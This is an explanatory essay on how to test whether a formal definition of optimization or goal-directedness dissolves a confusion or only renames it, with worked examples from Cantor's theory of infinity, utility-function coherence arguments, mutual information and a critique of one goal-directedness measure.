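# How to tell whether a formal definition of optimization removes a confusion or only renames it

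## What it means for a definition to remove a confusion

In ordinary speech, to optimize is to make something as good as possible. Researchers who study advanced AI use the word more broadly, for anything that pushes the world toward a narrow set of outcomes, such as a chess program heading for checkmate, natural selection producing eyes, or a company raising its profits. They also use "goal-directedness" for the degree to which a system's behavior or internal workings aim at a goal. Arguments about whether people could control a very capable machine rely heavily on both terms, and several researchers have tried to replace these loose terms with formulas.

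A formal definition of optimization can be a real advance, or it can be the old idea in new notation. The two look much alike, since both come with symbols, defined terms and perhaps a theorem. A reader who mistakes new notation for an advance becomes more confident without learning anything, and may build further work on the definition.

### Deconfusion

Nate Soares (2018) called the removal of confusion "deconfusion", which he described as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He was writing in the November 2018 research update of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he was executive director. MIRI is a nonprofit that worked on the theory of aligned AI (roughly, AI that does what its makers intend), but people now apply the term to any subject. The discussion site LessWrong quotes the same wording in its entry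 on deconfusion.

Soares's main illustration is infinity. At ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides, which seems to give 8 = 0. He adds that the best mathematicians of 1700 were no better off. By twenty he was no longer confused, because although he was no match for Georg Cantor as a mathematician, he had learned the concepts that Cantor and others developed in the nineteenth century.

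Galileo had stated the difficulty in 1638, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity* (2021) recounts. There seem to be fewer squares (1, 4, 9 and so on) than natural numbers (1, 2, 3 and so on), because the squares are only some of the natural numbers. Yet every number has exactly one square, so the two collections pair off with nothing left over, which suggests there are equally many. These two intuitions conflict only for infinite collections, and Galileo concluded that "equal", "greater" and "less" do not apply to them.

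Cantor kept the pairing intuition and dropped the other. He defined two collections as the same size when some one-to-one pairing between them exists, so anyone can check the answer to the ten-year-old's question. Suppose eight newcomers join the front of an endless queue numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The newcomers take the numbers 1 to 8, and person *n* moves to number *n* + 8. Everyone has their own number and no number is free, so the queue is the same size as before.

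We can also show why subtraction fails. Suppose infinitely many people leave the original queue. If everybody leaves, nobody remains. If everybody behind the eighth person leaves, eight remain. If only the even-numbered people leave, infinitely many remain. By Cantor's standard, the same number of people left each time, so "infinity minus infinity" has no single value. We therefore can't subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, and 8 = 0 never follows. The definition also led Cantor to prove that the real numbers cannot be paired off with the natural numbers, so some infinities are larger than others. Galileo's conclusion had ruled out asking whether one infinity could be larger than another.

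Cantor's concept of size is not the only correct one. In the early 2000s Benci, Di Nasso and Forti developed a theory of "numerosities" that keeps the intuition Cantor dropped, that a whole is larger than its part. In this theory there are fewer squares than natural numbers. Mancosu, in *Measuring the Size of Infinite Collections of Natural Numbers*, asks in his subtitle whether Cantor's theory was inevitable, and notes how powerful the rival intuition has been throughout the history of the subject. Someone who knows both theories can say which sense of "how many" they mean and what follows from it, which is enough to stop the contradictions whichever theory they prefer.

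Soares emphasizes that this kind of clarity can pass from person to person. Michael Faraday understood a great deal about electromagnetism but could pass it on only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read them and compressed them into a few equations. Soares gives a similar example from his own field. He recalls that in 1998 serious people would say that the economy is already superintelligent, or that a machine clever enough to kill everyone would also be clever enough to see that it shouldn't. He thinks a fourteen-year-old can now avoid most of this confusion by reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. This example is weaker than the one about infinity, because many people would still defend some of the statements he calls confused, and no proof settles the matter.

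### Optimization as a confused topic

In 2018, Soares wrote that if someone pushed him to explain what he meant by "optimization" or "aiming", he would need to be careful to avoid nonsense. He took this as a sign that he was still confused somewhere in the area.

Soares was worried partly for a practical reason. Training an AI system to optimize for some target X need not produce a system that optimizes for X internally. Evolution, for example, selected genomes for reproduction, but the resulting brains pursue things that merely went along with reproduction in the past, which is why people enjoy ice cream and use birth control. Soares could list reasons to expect a similar gap in AI, but he admitted that he could not say much about large parts of the question without talking nonsense.

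John Maxwell soon pointed to one possible cause in a comment on *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018), which linked to Soares's post. He observed that people in machine learning almost always use "optimization" in its mathematical sense, for finding the highest or lowest value of a function. MIRI used it both in that sense and for an agent changing its surroundings to suit its preferences. Mathematical optimization starts from a function and ends with a point, such as the list of numbers that makes an error as small as possible, while an agent starts from one state of the world and ends with another.

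Maxwell thought the two activities had little in common beyond their associations. That may go too far, because an agent can contain a mathematical optimizer. A chess program, for example, searches for the move with the highest score and changes the board by playing it. Still, his comment is a good example of how to identify a confusion about optimization precisely. In a sentence about "optimizing for X", the same word can shift from describing the training procedure to describing the trained system.

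Soares gave another case that is harder to untangle. Nobody expects the game-playing programs Deep Blue and AlphaGo to take over the world, even with enormous computing power, because they reason only about a board. So some dangers seem to begin only when a system reasons about the real world. But what counts as reasoning about the real world? It can't require a correct physics, since ancient hunter-gatherers did it without one. Then why does a picture of a forest full of spirits count as a picture of reality, when a chessboard doesn't? Soares suspected that these questions were themselves confused and offered them only to point to the problem.

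### Why success is hard to recognize

Soares's own account makes it difficult to tell when a proposed definition has removed this kind of confusion. He remarks in a footnote that the result of deconfusion usually sounds obviously true once stated, which makes it hard to present as an achievement. He also apologizes that the papers he had written for academic publication did a poor job of explaining what he had been confused about beforehand.

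A renamed idea also sounds obvious. Readers accept "An optimizer is a system that optimizes" because it has no content, but they may accept "Collections that pair off exactly are equal in number" because they absorbed it years ago. Some successful definitions don't sound obvious. In a 1903 passage quoted by Mancosu, well after Cantor had developed the theory, Bertrand Russell admitted that the possibility of a whole and its part having equally many terms was "shocking to common sense". How easily readers accept a definition is therefore poor evidence of whether it removes a confusion.

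Soares also said that outsiders had to judge MIRI's results mostly from abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding allowed anyone to do. He was pleased with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, because a few years earlier nobody could write down any such theory. He said that many at MIRI had long-term models of which short-term feats indicate progress, but he did not set those models out. When he claimed some history of success for the institute, he added "according to me, at least". His post describes deconfusion and gives many examples, but it does not include a test that a reader could apply to a new formula.

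### Reduction, for a purpose

Three years later, *Looking Deeper at Deconfusion* (2021), by the alignment researcher Adam Shimi, added some of the missing structure. It describes deconfusion as dissolving a confusion by reducing its subject to ideas that are less confused and better understood, with an application in mind.

People who are confused, in the sense meant here, may contradict themselves from one day to the next, keep using a word without noticing that its meaning has changed, or argue with a colleague for an hour without either of them finding the point on which they differ. Usually they have only a nagging sense that something is wrong. Shimi observes that if they could state the problem clearly, they would already have begun to solve it. Confusion in this sense differs from ignorance, which a student can cure by reading the textbook.

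The demand for reduction fits the example of infinity closely. Cantor explained "the same size" by pairing, and one can check a pairing without already understanding infinite numbers, or even numbers at all. For example, a child who cannot count can see that there is a cup for every saucer.

The application is the more surprising part of the definition. Shimi recommends looking for the version of an intuition that helps with the task at hand, rather than for its essence. In mathematics, for example, Cantor's theory of counting has an unending series of larger and larger infinities. For lengths and areas, mathematicians often use the extended real numbers, which have a single positive infinity with nothing beyond it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The answer to "Is there anything larger than infinity?" is therefore yes in the first system and no in the second. Both answers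 are correct, so the question isn't definite until the person asking it says what the infinity is for.

Shimi says that anyone with a little practice can produce a formal definition. The hard part, he says, is arguing that it captures the concept and dissolves the confusion, and that no other formal object would follow from the same argument. He proposes checking whether a finished definition fits the intuitions one started from and whether it helps with the application. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, examines the gap between what a system's training rewards and what the trained system pursues. Shimi considers it a partial deconfusion because it divided the alignment problem in a new way and offered incomplete definitions of some of the pieces.

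Shimi believes that these checks make deconfusion easier to refute than most formal fundamental research, which seems optimistic. Cantor's definition doesn't fit one of the two intuitions that Galileo started from, so it would have failed a strict version of the fit requirement. The usefulness requirement is too easy to meet, because Shimi accepts anything as an application, including curiosity, and almost any formula will satisfy somebody's curiosity. He concedes that people may dispute the answers to both questions, and says that his account is not yet a definition. His checks are a reasonable start, but they still need to be made strict enough for a formula to fail them.

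### Relabeling

Molière's 1673 comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* contains a famous example of the opposite of deconfusion. A panel of doctors asks a candidate why opium makes people sleep. He replies that it contains a "dormitive virtue", a sleep-inducing power, whose nature is to make the senses drowsy. The doctors applaud and admit him to the profession.

Philosophers have agreed for centuries that this is a bad explanation, though they differ about why. Taylor's *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle* sets out the main complaints. If having the power just means that opium regularly puts people to sleep, the explanation is circular. Joseph Glanvill, writing in 1665 about the claim that fire burns by virtue of its heat, called it "an empty dry return to the Question". If the power is something further that underlies the regularity, it is mysterious, because the candidate has told us only that it causes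 sleep. A third complaint is that the answer leaves out the mechanism. Modern pharmacology supplies one: the active compounds in opium bind to particular receptors in the nervous system. A chemist can infer from this, but not from the dormitive virtue, that a drug which occupies the same receptors without activating them should reverse the effect, and such drugs exist.

A definition written in symbols can have the same problem. Suppose somebody writes Opt(*s*) for the degree to which a system *s* optimizes, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calls *s* an optimizer when Opt(*s*) is greater than ½. We can then prove that if *t* is an optimizer and Opt(*s*) is at least as large as Opt(*t*), *s* is an optimizer too. But to score a thermostat, we must first decide how much it optimizes, and we have only our original intuition to go on. The complaints about opium apply here too. If a high score only records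 that the system keeps reaching its target, it cannot explain why the system does so. If the score measures some inner property, the formula doesn't specify which one.

Relabeling is restating an intuition in formal notation without changing what a well-informed reader can infer, decide or do. The reader must be well informed because a formula may teach a newcomer something while adding nothing for a person who already has the intuition behind it. Taylor points out, for example, that the candidate's answer directs attention to the opium and away from the sleepers and their surroundings. That would inform a person who had no idea whether the drug or the warm room was responsible, but not the doctors, who had just asked why opium causes sleep.

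### Terms and definitions

Formal work on optimization uses a few technical terms. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, a simple thermostat switches the heating on with probability 1 below 19 degrees and off with probability 1 otherwise. A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes, such as 3 for tea, 2 for coffee and 0 for nothing to drink. A *bit* measures one halving of a set of equally likely possibilities. Narrowing eight possibilities down to one takes three bits, and narrowing a thousand down to one takes about ten. In general, narrowing the possibilities to a share *p* of them takes −log₂ *p* bits.

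The main proposals describe three different kinds of things: outcomes, physical systems and decisions. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *optimization power* rates an outcome by measuring, in bits, how small a share of the possible outcomes is at least as good. Alex Flint's *optimizing system* is a closed physical system that tends to move from many starting states to a small target set despite disturbances. *Maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), a measure from 2024, scores a decision by how well we can predict it if we suppose that it optimizes a given utility function.

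## Recording the confusion before reading the formula

Before studying a formula for optimization, a reader should write down what people were confused about, because this is harder to do honestly afterwards. A good definition sounds obvious once stated, as Soares noticed, so the reader soon forgets which questions used to be difficult. A bad definition answers only the questions that its symbols can express, and the reader may come to think that nobody had any others.

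The record needn't state the problem clearly. It can contain symptoms, examples and purposes.

### What to write down

A record of the confusion starts with questions on which informed people contradict themselves. Someone may insist in one conversation that evolution has no goals, then argue in the next that evolution "wanted" genes to spread but got birth control instead. The record states each question, the conflicting answers and why each answer is tempting.

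The next step is to list things that clearly fall under the concept, things that clearly don't, and things people argue about. Shimi recommends listing positive and negative examples to make progress before any mathematics exists. In *When Are Circular Definitions A Problem?*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth goes further, saying that in non-mathematical writing a definition is usually a mistake and a few examples would do better. People easily forget the negative examples, but they matter because a formula that gives everything a high score will pass any test that contains only positive ones.

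The record should also include what the concept will be used for. According to *32. What Do You Want That Definition For, Anyway?* (2025), a blog post on designing concepts, what to make of a test case depends on these uses. If a definition gives an odd answer about a thermostat, we can't tell whether that matters until we know what we want the definition for.

Wentworth advises working out what each use of a concept requires, formalizing the concept separately for each use, and then trying to unify the results. He compares this to triangulation and doesn't generally expect a good result from fewer than three uses. He warns against starting with one use and perhaps getting to the others some day.

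Looking at each use of a concept separately helps because some requirements are easier to notice in context. A driver, for example, soon finds that one-way streets can make the distance from A to B differ from the distance from B to A. The driver can then check whether the same is true of hiking. It is if we measure distance in walking time, since climbing is slower than descending. Someone who began with "distance in general" might have assumed that direction never matters.

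Three similar uses are little more informative than one. Wentworth looks for uses that seem as different as possible but still appear to involve the same phenomenon.

### Two traps of formalization

Shimi trained in theoretical computer science, where researchers can check a solution far more systematically than in his current field. He describes two mistakes that people with that background tend to make.

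One mistake is to formalize too early. A researcher whose informal argument has failed turns to equations with relief, writes down an ad hoc formula and starts proving things about it. The proofs may be correct, but the researcher has stopped checking whether the formula matches the original idea and may never have asked what its intended use requires. Shimi admits that he did this with a measure of goal-directedness.

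He suggests treating feeling certain about a new formula as a warning. He also recommends a "pre-mortem", which means supposing the formula is wrong and searching for where it fails. In one pre-mortem, he looked for cases in which his formalization of goal-directedness could barely separate a goal from its opposite. It also helps to build several toy models that contradict one another, since nobody can then pick one without further thought. Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, told him that he deliberately keeps a problem vague until its final form becomes clear.

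The other mistake is to judge the result as pure mathematics, by its difficulty, elegance or generality. In Shimi's experience, most deconfusion needs only basic objects such as graphs and probability distributions. He mentions one possible exception, infra-Bayesianism, a theory of decisions under severe uncertainty that relies on measure theory and functional analysis. An elegant model that leaves out an important detail of the concept is at best a simplified version, and Shimi would take accuracy over elegance. Generality deserves little credit when no use requires it. If every application takes place in ordinary Euclidean space, extending the formula to all topological spaces takes a lot of work and has no practical benefit.

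Shimi also sees value in formal work, because an exact statement keeps its meaning while people argue about it. He advises philosophers and social scientists, who may distrust formulas, to try more mathematical models. One reader objected that someone who has really resolved a confusion should need little extra effort to formalize the result. Shimi replied that the need for a formal version depends on the application. Programmers need one to put a concept into code, but many other people don't. The objection still seems partly right, because if attempts to make an idea exact keep failing, some confusion probably remains.

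### A sample record for optimization

Researchers have no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, according to *Defining optimization*, a wiki page by the research group Dovetail. People tend to feel that they know one when they see one, but this feeling becomes unreliable on at least four questions.

Does a thermostat optimize? It brings a room to 19 degrees from many starting temperatures, and does so again after somebody opens a window. That is much of what we mean by pushing the world toward a narrow set of outcomes. But a ball in a bowl also settles at the bottom from many starting points and returns there after a push, and few people think of it as an optimizer. The bottom of the bowl is an *attractor*, a state toward which a system moves from nearby states. Most attempts to define optimization include attractors, as *Defining optimization* acknowledges. Dovetail's researchers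 tend to accept this and say that agents are the more interesting class of optimizers. Anyone who wants to include the thermostat and exclude the ball has to name a difference between them. Complexity is a poor candidate, because the working part of a thermostat can be a single strip of metal.

People also disagree about whether optimization depends on a system's behavior or its mechanism. AlphaGo uses a neural network to evaluate positions and a search to explore possible continuations. Without the search, the network still plays Go very well, although it no longer compares many continuations. A spectator who saw only the moves would find it hard to tell which version was playing. Do both versions optimize for winning, or only the one that searches?

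Shimi once argued that goal-directedness must depend on behavior alone. He wanted to use the concept to predict whether AI systems would be safe and competitive, and both depend on behavior. He concluded that two systems that always behave alike should get the same goal-directedness score, even if one is a gigantic lookup table. Critics answered that goals cause behavior, and that we don't have to define a cause by its effects. Anger, for example, helps us predict whether someone will start a fight, but an angry person may be tired and go to bed instead, and a calm person can pretend to be angry. Shimi conceded that one of his arguments probably failed, but he still wanted systems that behave identically to get the same score.

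It is also unclear whether optimization is always relative to a goal. A chess program that is excellent at winning does terribly if the goal is to lose, so it seems we should say what a system optimizes *for*. Yet people speak of "a powerful optimizer" without knowing its goal, and some of the worry about advanced AI takes this form. If we leave the goal open, though, we can look back at any course of events and call its exact outcome the target. Dovetail's researchers don't consider this a serious challenge, but they think a good definition must clear it up.

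It's unclear when we can compare two amounts of optimization. If one chess program beats another in ninety games out of a hundred, we can call the winner better at reaching checkmate, but it's much less clear whether the winner optimizes more than a beaver building a dam. Shimi hoped only for a *partial order*, a ranking in which some pairs can't be compared. But the claim that future machines will optimize far more strongly than people seems to require comparisons across very different tasks.

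In an *ergodic* system, every trajectory eventually spreads out over the possible states, so no target state lasts. Physical systems often follow ergodic laws, yet we see what looks like optimization all around us. *Defining optimization* therefore raises the possibility that optimization is a temporary property of a trajectory.

A reader could write down the following judgments about cases before seeing any formula. Some people would judge one or two of the cases differently.

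| Case | Does it optimize? | Why the case is useful |
|---|---|---|
| A chess program searching for checkmate | Clearly yes | It has an explicit target and compares ways to reach it |
| Natural selection producing eyes | Clearly yes, in the broad sense | It has no plan and no picture of the result |
| A robot whose motors follow a random number generator | Clearly no | Every run still ends in some particular outcome |
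| A bottle of water with its cap on | Clearly no | The cap greatly narrows where the water can go |
| A thermostat | Disputed | It corrects disturbances by a very simple mechanism |
| A ball settling in a bowl | Disputed | It returns to one state without any separate controller |
| AlphaGo's network without the search | Disputed | It plays well but doesn't compare possible games |

People want a definition of optimization for different uses, and here are three. Shimi wanted to predict how safe an AI system would be and how well it would perform, so he needed a definition that helps forecast behavior in new situations. One of his critics cared more about human goals, because asking whether an AI does what people want only makes sense if people can want things. That use requires a definition that still applies to people who procrastinate and change their minds. Soares worries that training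 for X may produce a system that pursues something else, so here researchers need a definition that gives them something to look for inside the trained system before it does any damage.

A formula may serve only one of these purposes. The critic suggested that Shimi find a better name for what he was formalizing if he didn't intend to capture much of what people mean by "goal-directedness".

### Replacing the names

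After recording the confusion, the reader can apply two quick checks to the formula. The first is to remove its suggestive names, which often lead readers to conclusions that don't follow from the formula.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott proposed this check in 1976, in a paper about bad habits in AI research, including his own. One of these was the "wishful mnemonic". Ireson-Paine's summary of the paper, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, explains that programmers name a part of a program after what they would like it to do, and because of the name they come to believe that it does it. Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes McDermott's example of a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND. McDermott wrote that the researcher should call it G0034 instead and see whether he can convince anyone that G0034 implements some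 part of understanding.

Mitchell found the habit still common decades later. For example, she cites a statement about AlphaGo's "goal" by DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis. She also discusses tests that researchers name after the skills they hope to measure, which have led to headlines claiming computers are overtaking people at reading.

Yudkowsky makes the check stricter in *Truly Part of You* by replacing every name at once. A program might store the fact that happiness is a state of mind as IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). After the replacement this becomes G1071(G1072, G1073), and nobody can tell that it is about happiness.

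We can do the same to a definition. If we rename the empty score Opt(*s*) from earlier G1, then G1(*s*) is a number between 0 and 1, and *s* is a G2 when G1(*s*) is greater than ½. The small theorem about optimizers still holds for G2s, but we have no idea whether a thermostat is a G2. Cantor's definition does much better. Two collections are G3 when some one-to-one pairing between them exists. A person who had never heard of Cantor could work out that the squares are G3 with the natural numbers and that the real numbers are not, and might guess that G3 has something to do with size.

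Suppose we rename Yudkowsky's optimization power G4. The G4 of an outcome is −log₂ of the share of possible outcomes that rank at least as high. If there are eight outcomes and the third best occurs, the share is 3/8 and G4 is about 1.4. If the best occurs, the share is 1/8 and G4 is 3. The calculation needs only a set of outcomes and a ranking, so the new name doesn't affect it. But G4 is also 3 if a machine picks one of the eight outcomes at random and happens to pick the best. Steering is not part of the definition, so a reader who took the score as proof that something had steered the world got that idea from the original name.

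The formula may still be useful, but its defenders need a further argument. They could point out that luck rarely produces a high score, since a random draw reaches 3 bits one time in eight and 10 bits about one time in a thousand. A high score is therefore a reason to suspect steering, whatever the score is called.

### Asking what the definition excludes

Some definitions pass the renaming check but are still empty because everything satisfies them. The second check is to ask what a definition excludes. The best-known definition in this field that fails this check is that a system maximizes some utility function.

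Many people had argued from theorems about consistent choice that a very intelligent machine would have to maximize a utility function. They relied especially on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet a few conditions acts as if maximizing *expected utility*, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. This seemed to imply that such machines would pursue goals. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that it doesn't. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarizes his argument in three lines: any behavior maximizes some utility function, not all behavior is goal-directed, so maximizing some utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed.

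Constructing the function shows why the first premise is true, even though it sounds false. Suppose a robot tosses a coin three times, moving its arm left for heads and right for tails, and its moves are left, right, right. We can define a utility function that gives each possible history one point for every move that matches this list, stopping at the first mismatch. The actual history earns 3, which is the highest possible utility. Left, right, left earns 2, the two histories that begin with left, left earn 1 each, and the four that begin with right earn 0. If the coin had landed differently, another function would have fitted equally well.

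(The rule that points stop at the first mismatch matters when runs differ in length. Without it, a system might do better by making one wrong move that gave it more time to collect points.)

We don't have to choose the utility function after the tosses. If we give every history a utility of 0 in advance, every policy achieves the maximum, including tossing a coin. But no function makes tossing a coin better than every alternative. If moving left is worth *a* and moving right is worth *b*, a fair coin earns (*a* + *b*)/2 on average, which is never more than the larger of the two. So "this policy maximizes some utility function" excludes nothing. The stricter version, "some utility function makes this policy the only best one", excludes the coin-tossing robot but still allows a robot that always twitches to the left.

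The inputs to the function also matter. Suppose a customer prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny to swap any fruit for one they prefer. A trader can exchange the customer's apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana and the banana for an apple, and collect three pennies. We can't assign numbers to the three fruits that fit these preferences, because the apple's number would have to be greater than itself. But if utility can depend on the entire history, we can say that the customer enjoys the cycle of trades, and the inconsistency disappears.

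Shah acknowledged that utility functions over momentary states of the world are more informative, but he saw no reason to assume that an AI system would have one. A common reply is that people train systems by rewarding results, and a system that runs in circles gets poor results. This is a good argument, and Shah accepts that people are likely to build goal-directed systems. But the argument rests on facts about how people build machines, and Shah's point was that the theorems alone don't establish that conclusion.

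Shah's critics accept his construction. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls his argument technically sound, but claims that he missed an important connection between consistency and goals. In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace describes a creature that twitches on the ground and has a utility function that returns 1 whatever it does. She nevertheless thinks that coherence arguments give some reason to expect goal-directed behavior.

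We can also give the definition content by requiring the utility function to be short. For a hundred coin tosses, the function we built has to list a hundred moves, so it is no shorter than a record of what the robot did, and it doesn't help predict the next toss. The function "1 for checkmate, 0 for anything else" is very short and helps predict a strong player's moves in positions nobody has seen before.

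This check tests a new definition by trying to make a clear negative from the record qualify as an optimizer. If the randomly moving robot qualifies as easily as the chess program, the definition hasn't separated optimization from anything. Passing the check shows little, because a definition can also exclude things for irrelevant reasons, such as weighing less than a ton.

### When a circular definition does harm

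The same check helps with circular definitions, which people often reject on sight. Wentworth gives an example in which circularity is a real problem. A tenant asks the landlord what counts as a big dog, and the landlord says any dog that isn't small. He then defines a small dog as any dog that isn't big. These definitions rule out a dog that is both or neither, but the tenant can't use them to work out whether any particular dog may move in.

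*When Are Circular Definitions A Problem?* locates the fault in redundancy, not in circularity alone. Wentworth defines two numbers by *x* = *y* − 1 and *y* = *x*/2. Each refers to the other, yet together they give *x* = −2 and *y* = −1. If we replace the second equation with *y* = *x* + 1, we get the landlord's problem. The new equation only repeats the first, so any number will do for *x*, as long as *y* is one larger.

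Statisticians routinely use circular definitions to sort data into groups. In a simple version, a point belongs to the group with the nearest center, and a group's center is the average of its points. For example, with the points 1, 2, 9 and 10, we might guess centers at 1 and 2. The first group is then just 1, and the second is 2, 9 and 10, so the new centers are 1 and 7. Now 2 is closer to 1 than to 7, so it changes groups, and the centers move to 1.5 and 9.5. After this nothing changes, so the two definitions and the data have determined the groups {1, 2} and {9, 10}. Other data may allow several solutions. Wentworth regards a small number of them as acceptable, but a definition that permits a continuum of solutions has a serious problem.

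"An optimizer is a system that pursues a goal, and a goal is what an optimizer pursues" is as redundant as the landlord's answer. Suppose instead that we define a person's goals as whatever best explains their actions given their beliefs, and their beliefs as whatever best explains their actions given their goals. These definitions don't simply repeat each other, and a person's actions supply some data, but the actions may not be enough to determine the person's goals. A woman who opens an umbrella in the rain may want to stay dry and believe that umbrellas keep water off, or she may want to get wet and believe that umbrellas let water through. Both pairs satisfy the definitions, so we need further evidence, such as what she has seen umbrellas do, to say what she wants.

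## Checking the formula for arbitrary choices

The reasons given for a formula can leave open which formula to use, just as Wentworth's redundant equations leave their solution open. The reasons may sound convincing but fit a dozen different formulas, in which case the author has picked one without saying why. A *free choice* is a feature of a formula that the stated reasons don't determine.

In 2021 Wentworth proposed testing whether the reasons for a definition single out one formula, up to mathematical equivalence. Switching from bits to tenths of a bit only changes the unit, so it doesn't count as a different formula. If several formulas fit the reasons equally well, he calls the chosen one a *proxy*, a quantity that agrees with the concept in ordinary cases but differs from it in others. He expects a proxy to fail once somebody optimizes against it.

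### Correlation and secret messages

Wentworth explains the test with a fictional story that uses real names. In the early twentieth century, researchers want to measure how much information one variable contains about another, such as how much a thermometer reading contains about an engine's temperature. The statistician Karl Pearson suggests the square of his correlation coefficient, which measures how closely two variables follow a straight line. The square is 0 when the variables are independent, and 1 only when each determines the other exactly.

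An engineer from Bell Telephone then asks how to keep military messages secret. The researchers advise him to reduce the correlation between the secret message and the visible signal to zero. A few years later, a colonel reports that the enemy has been reading the messages. Claude Shannon of Bell Labs suggests using a different quantity, called *mutual information*, and the leak stops when the engineers reduce it to zero.

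We can check the mathematics here without relying on the invented history. One reader complained, reasonably, that such history can mislead people, as the economists' story that money grew out of barter has done.

Suppose the secret *X* is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and the visible signal is *Y* = *X*². The correlation is zero if the average of *XY* equals the average of *X* times the average of *Y*. The four values of *XY* are −8, −1, 1 and 8, which average 0, and *X* also averages 0, so the correlation is zero. Yet an enemy who sees a 4 knows the secret is either −2 or 2.

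Mutual information is the average number of bits we need to communicate *X*, minus the average number we need if the recipient already knows *Y*. If *X* has four equally likely values, communicating it takes 2 bits. If knowing *Y* leaves only two of those values to choose between, communicating *X* takes 1 bit, so *X* and *Y* share 1 bit. If *X* is visible and *Y* is secret instead, an enemy who sees *X* learns all of *Y*, even though the correlation between *X* and *Y* is still zero.

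Other formulas share the two sensible properties of Pearson's formula. Wentworth's example is the squared correlation between *e*ˣ and *e*ʸ, which is also 0 for independent variables and reaches 1 only when each variable determines the other. For our secret and signal, it is about 0.14. The two formulas therefore give different answers about whether there is a leak, although the reasons for using the first support the second equally well.

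Bell's engineers could patch the problem by requiring zero correlation for more and more functions of *X* and *Y*. Requiring it for all functions would make the two variables independent, which is the same as zero mutual information. Shannon's argument leads to the same condition in one step. If we ask how many bits the recipient saves by knowing *Y*, we don't have to choose whether to use squares or exponentials. Wentworth says that this argument, with a couple of approximations, determines the formula completely.

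### Why a free choice matters

Shimi suggested thinking of the reasons as a set of equations and the definition as their solution. If there is exactly one solution, any other property we expect of the concept either holds for that formula or we were wrong to expect it. For example, we expected "no information" to keep messages safe, and under Shannon's formula it does. If there are many solutions, a property we expect may hold for some and fail for others, and we have no reason to think we picked a good one.

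A reader asked why there should be only one correct formula. Wentworth replied that the reasons for choosing a formula may legitimately pick out a whole set of them. For example, the equation *x*² + *y*² + *z*² = 1 describes every point on a sphere, which is fine if we want a sphere. If we want a particular circle, we could add the equation *z* = 4*x* − *y*, but if nothing supports that equation, we have no reason to expect it to give the right circle. Similarly, he says that if a concept has blurred edges, the mathematics should have blurred edges in the same places.

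The claim about optimization rests on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they optimize for it. Enemy codebreakers create this kind of pressure because they search for cases where the correlation is zero but the message isn't secret. Wentworth's careful version of the claim is that without a unique formula, we lose our main reason to expect the measure to keep working under optimization. In an argument with Shimi, he made the stronger claim that proxies always break down.

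The careful version is better supported. Suppose a formula is never more than 1 point away from the true value, and the best available option is truly worth 10. The formula gives that option at least 9, so the highest-scoring option also scores at least 9 and is truly worth at least 8. Optimizing for this formula therefore loses at most 2 points, however arbitrary the formula is. Wentworth himself has made a similar point, that Goodhart problems concern how a measure generalizes and not how closely it approximates. For each free choice in a formula, we need to know how far it can move the score.

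### Shimi's measure of goal-directedness

The test grew out of an argument about *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness* (2021), in which Shimi proposed using four numbers to describe how a system's behavior relates to a goal. One depends on the length of the shortest program that computes the goal. The others measure how widely the system reaches the goal across environments, how quickly it does so compared with the best possible policy, and how well the goal explains what the system does.

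Shimi called these numbers "sufficient statistics", meaning a summary that keeps everything in the data relevant to a question. If we toss a bent coin a hundred times, the number of heads contains all the evidence about the bend, and the order of the tosses adds nothing. Wentworth objected that Shimi had given reasons to think his numbers were relevant, but had not argued that they were the only things that were. He then examined the last number, which Shimi called explainability.

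To calculate it, we first train a second policy by rewarding it for reaching the goal. It needn't be the best possible policy, only a decent one. The training gives us *action values*: for each situation *s* and action *a*, the number *q*(*s*, *a*) estimates the total reward that follows from taking *a*. We then watch the original system for *T* steps and compare each action *a*ₜ it takes with the best one available:

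deviation = (1/*T*) × the sum over all steps of [max *q*(*s*ₜ, *a*) − *q*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)] / max *q*(*s*ₜ, *a*)

A small deviation means that the system mostly does what a policy pursuing the goal would favor.

If a system chooses between two actions worth 10 and 8 in a single step and takes the second, the deviation is (10 − 8)/10 = 0.2. Adding 10 to both values leaves every preference the same, including preferences between gambles. But the deviation falls to (20 − 18)/20 = 0.1, so the goal appears to explain the behavior twice as well. Adding 1,000 instead lowers the deviation to about 0.002. Anyone could therefore make a system look goal-directed by rewriting the goal in this way, without changing the system.

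Shimi's choice of reward makes the problem worse. He gives −1 for every state except the goal, which gets 0, so the action values are typically negative. If the best action is worth −2 and the system takes one worth −4, the formula gives (−2 + 4)/(−2) = −1, which makes no sense as an average deviation because it is negative.

Wentworth asked Shimi not to get too caught up in this one defect, because the broader problem was that nothing had determined the formula in the first place. Why not add 3 to the denominator, he asked, or take logarithms of the values first? The results for our example are:

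| Formula | Actions worth 10 and 8 | Actions worth 20 and 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Shimi's | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| With 3 added to the denominator | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| With logarithms of the values | 0.10 | 0.04 |

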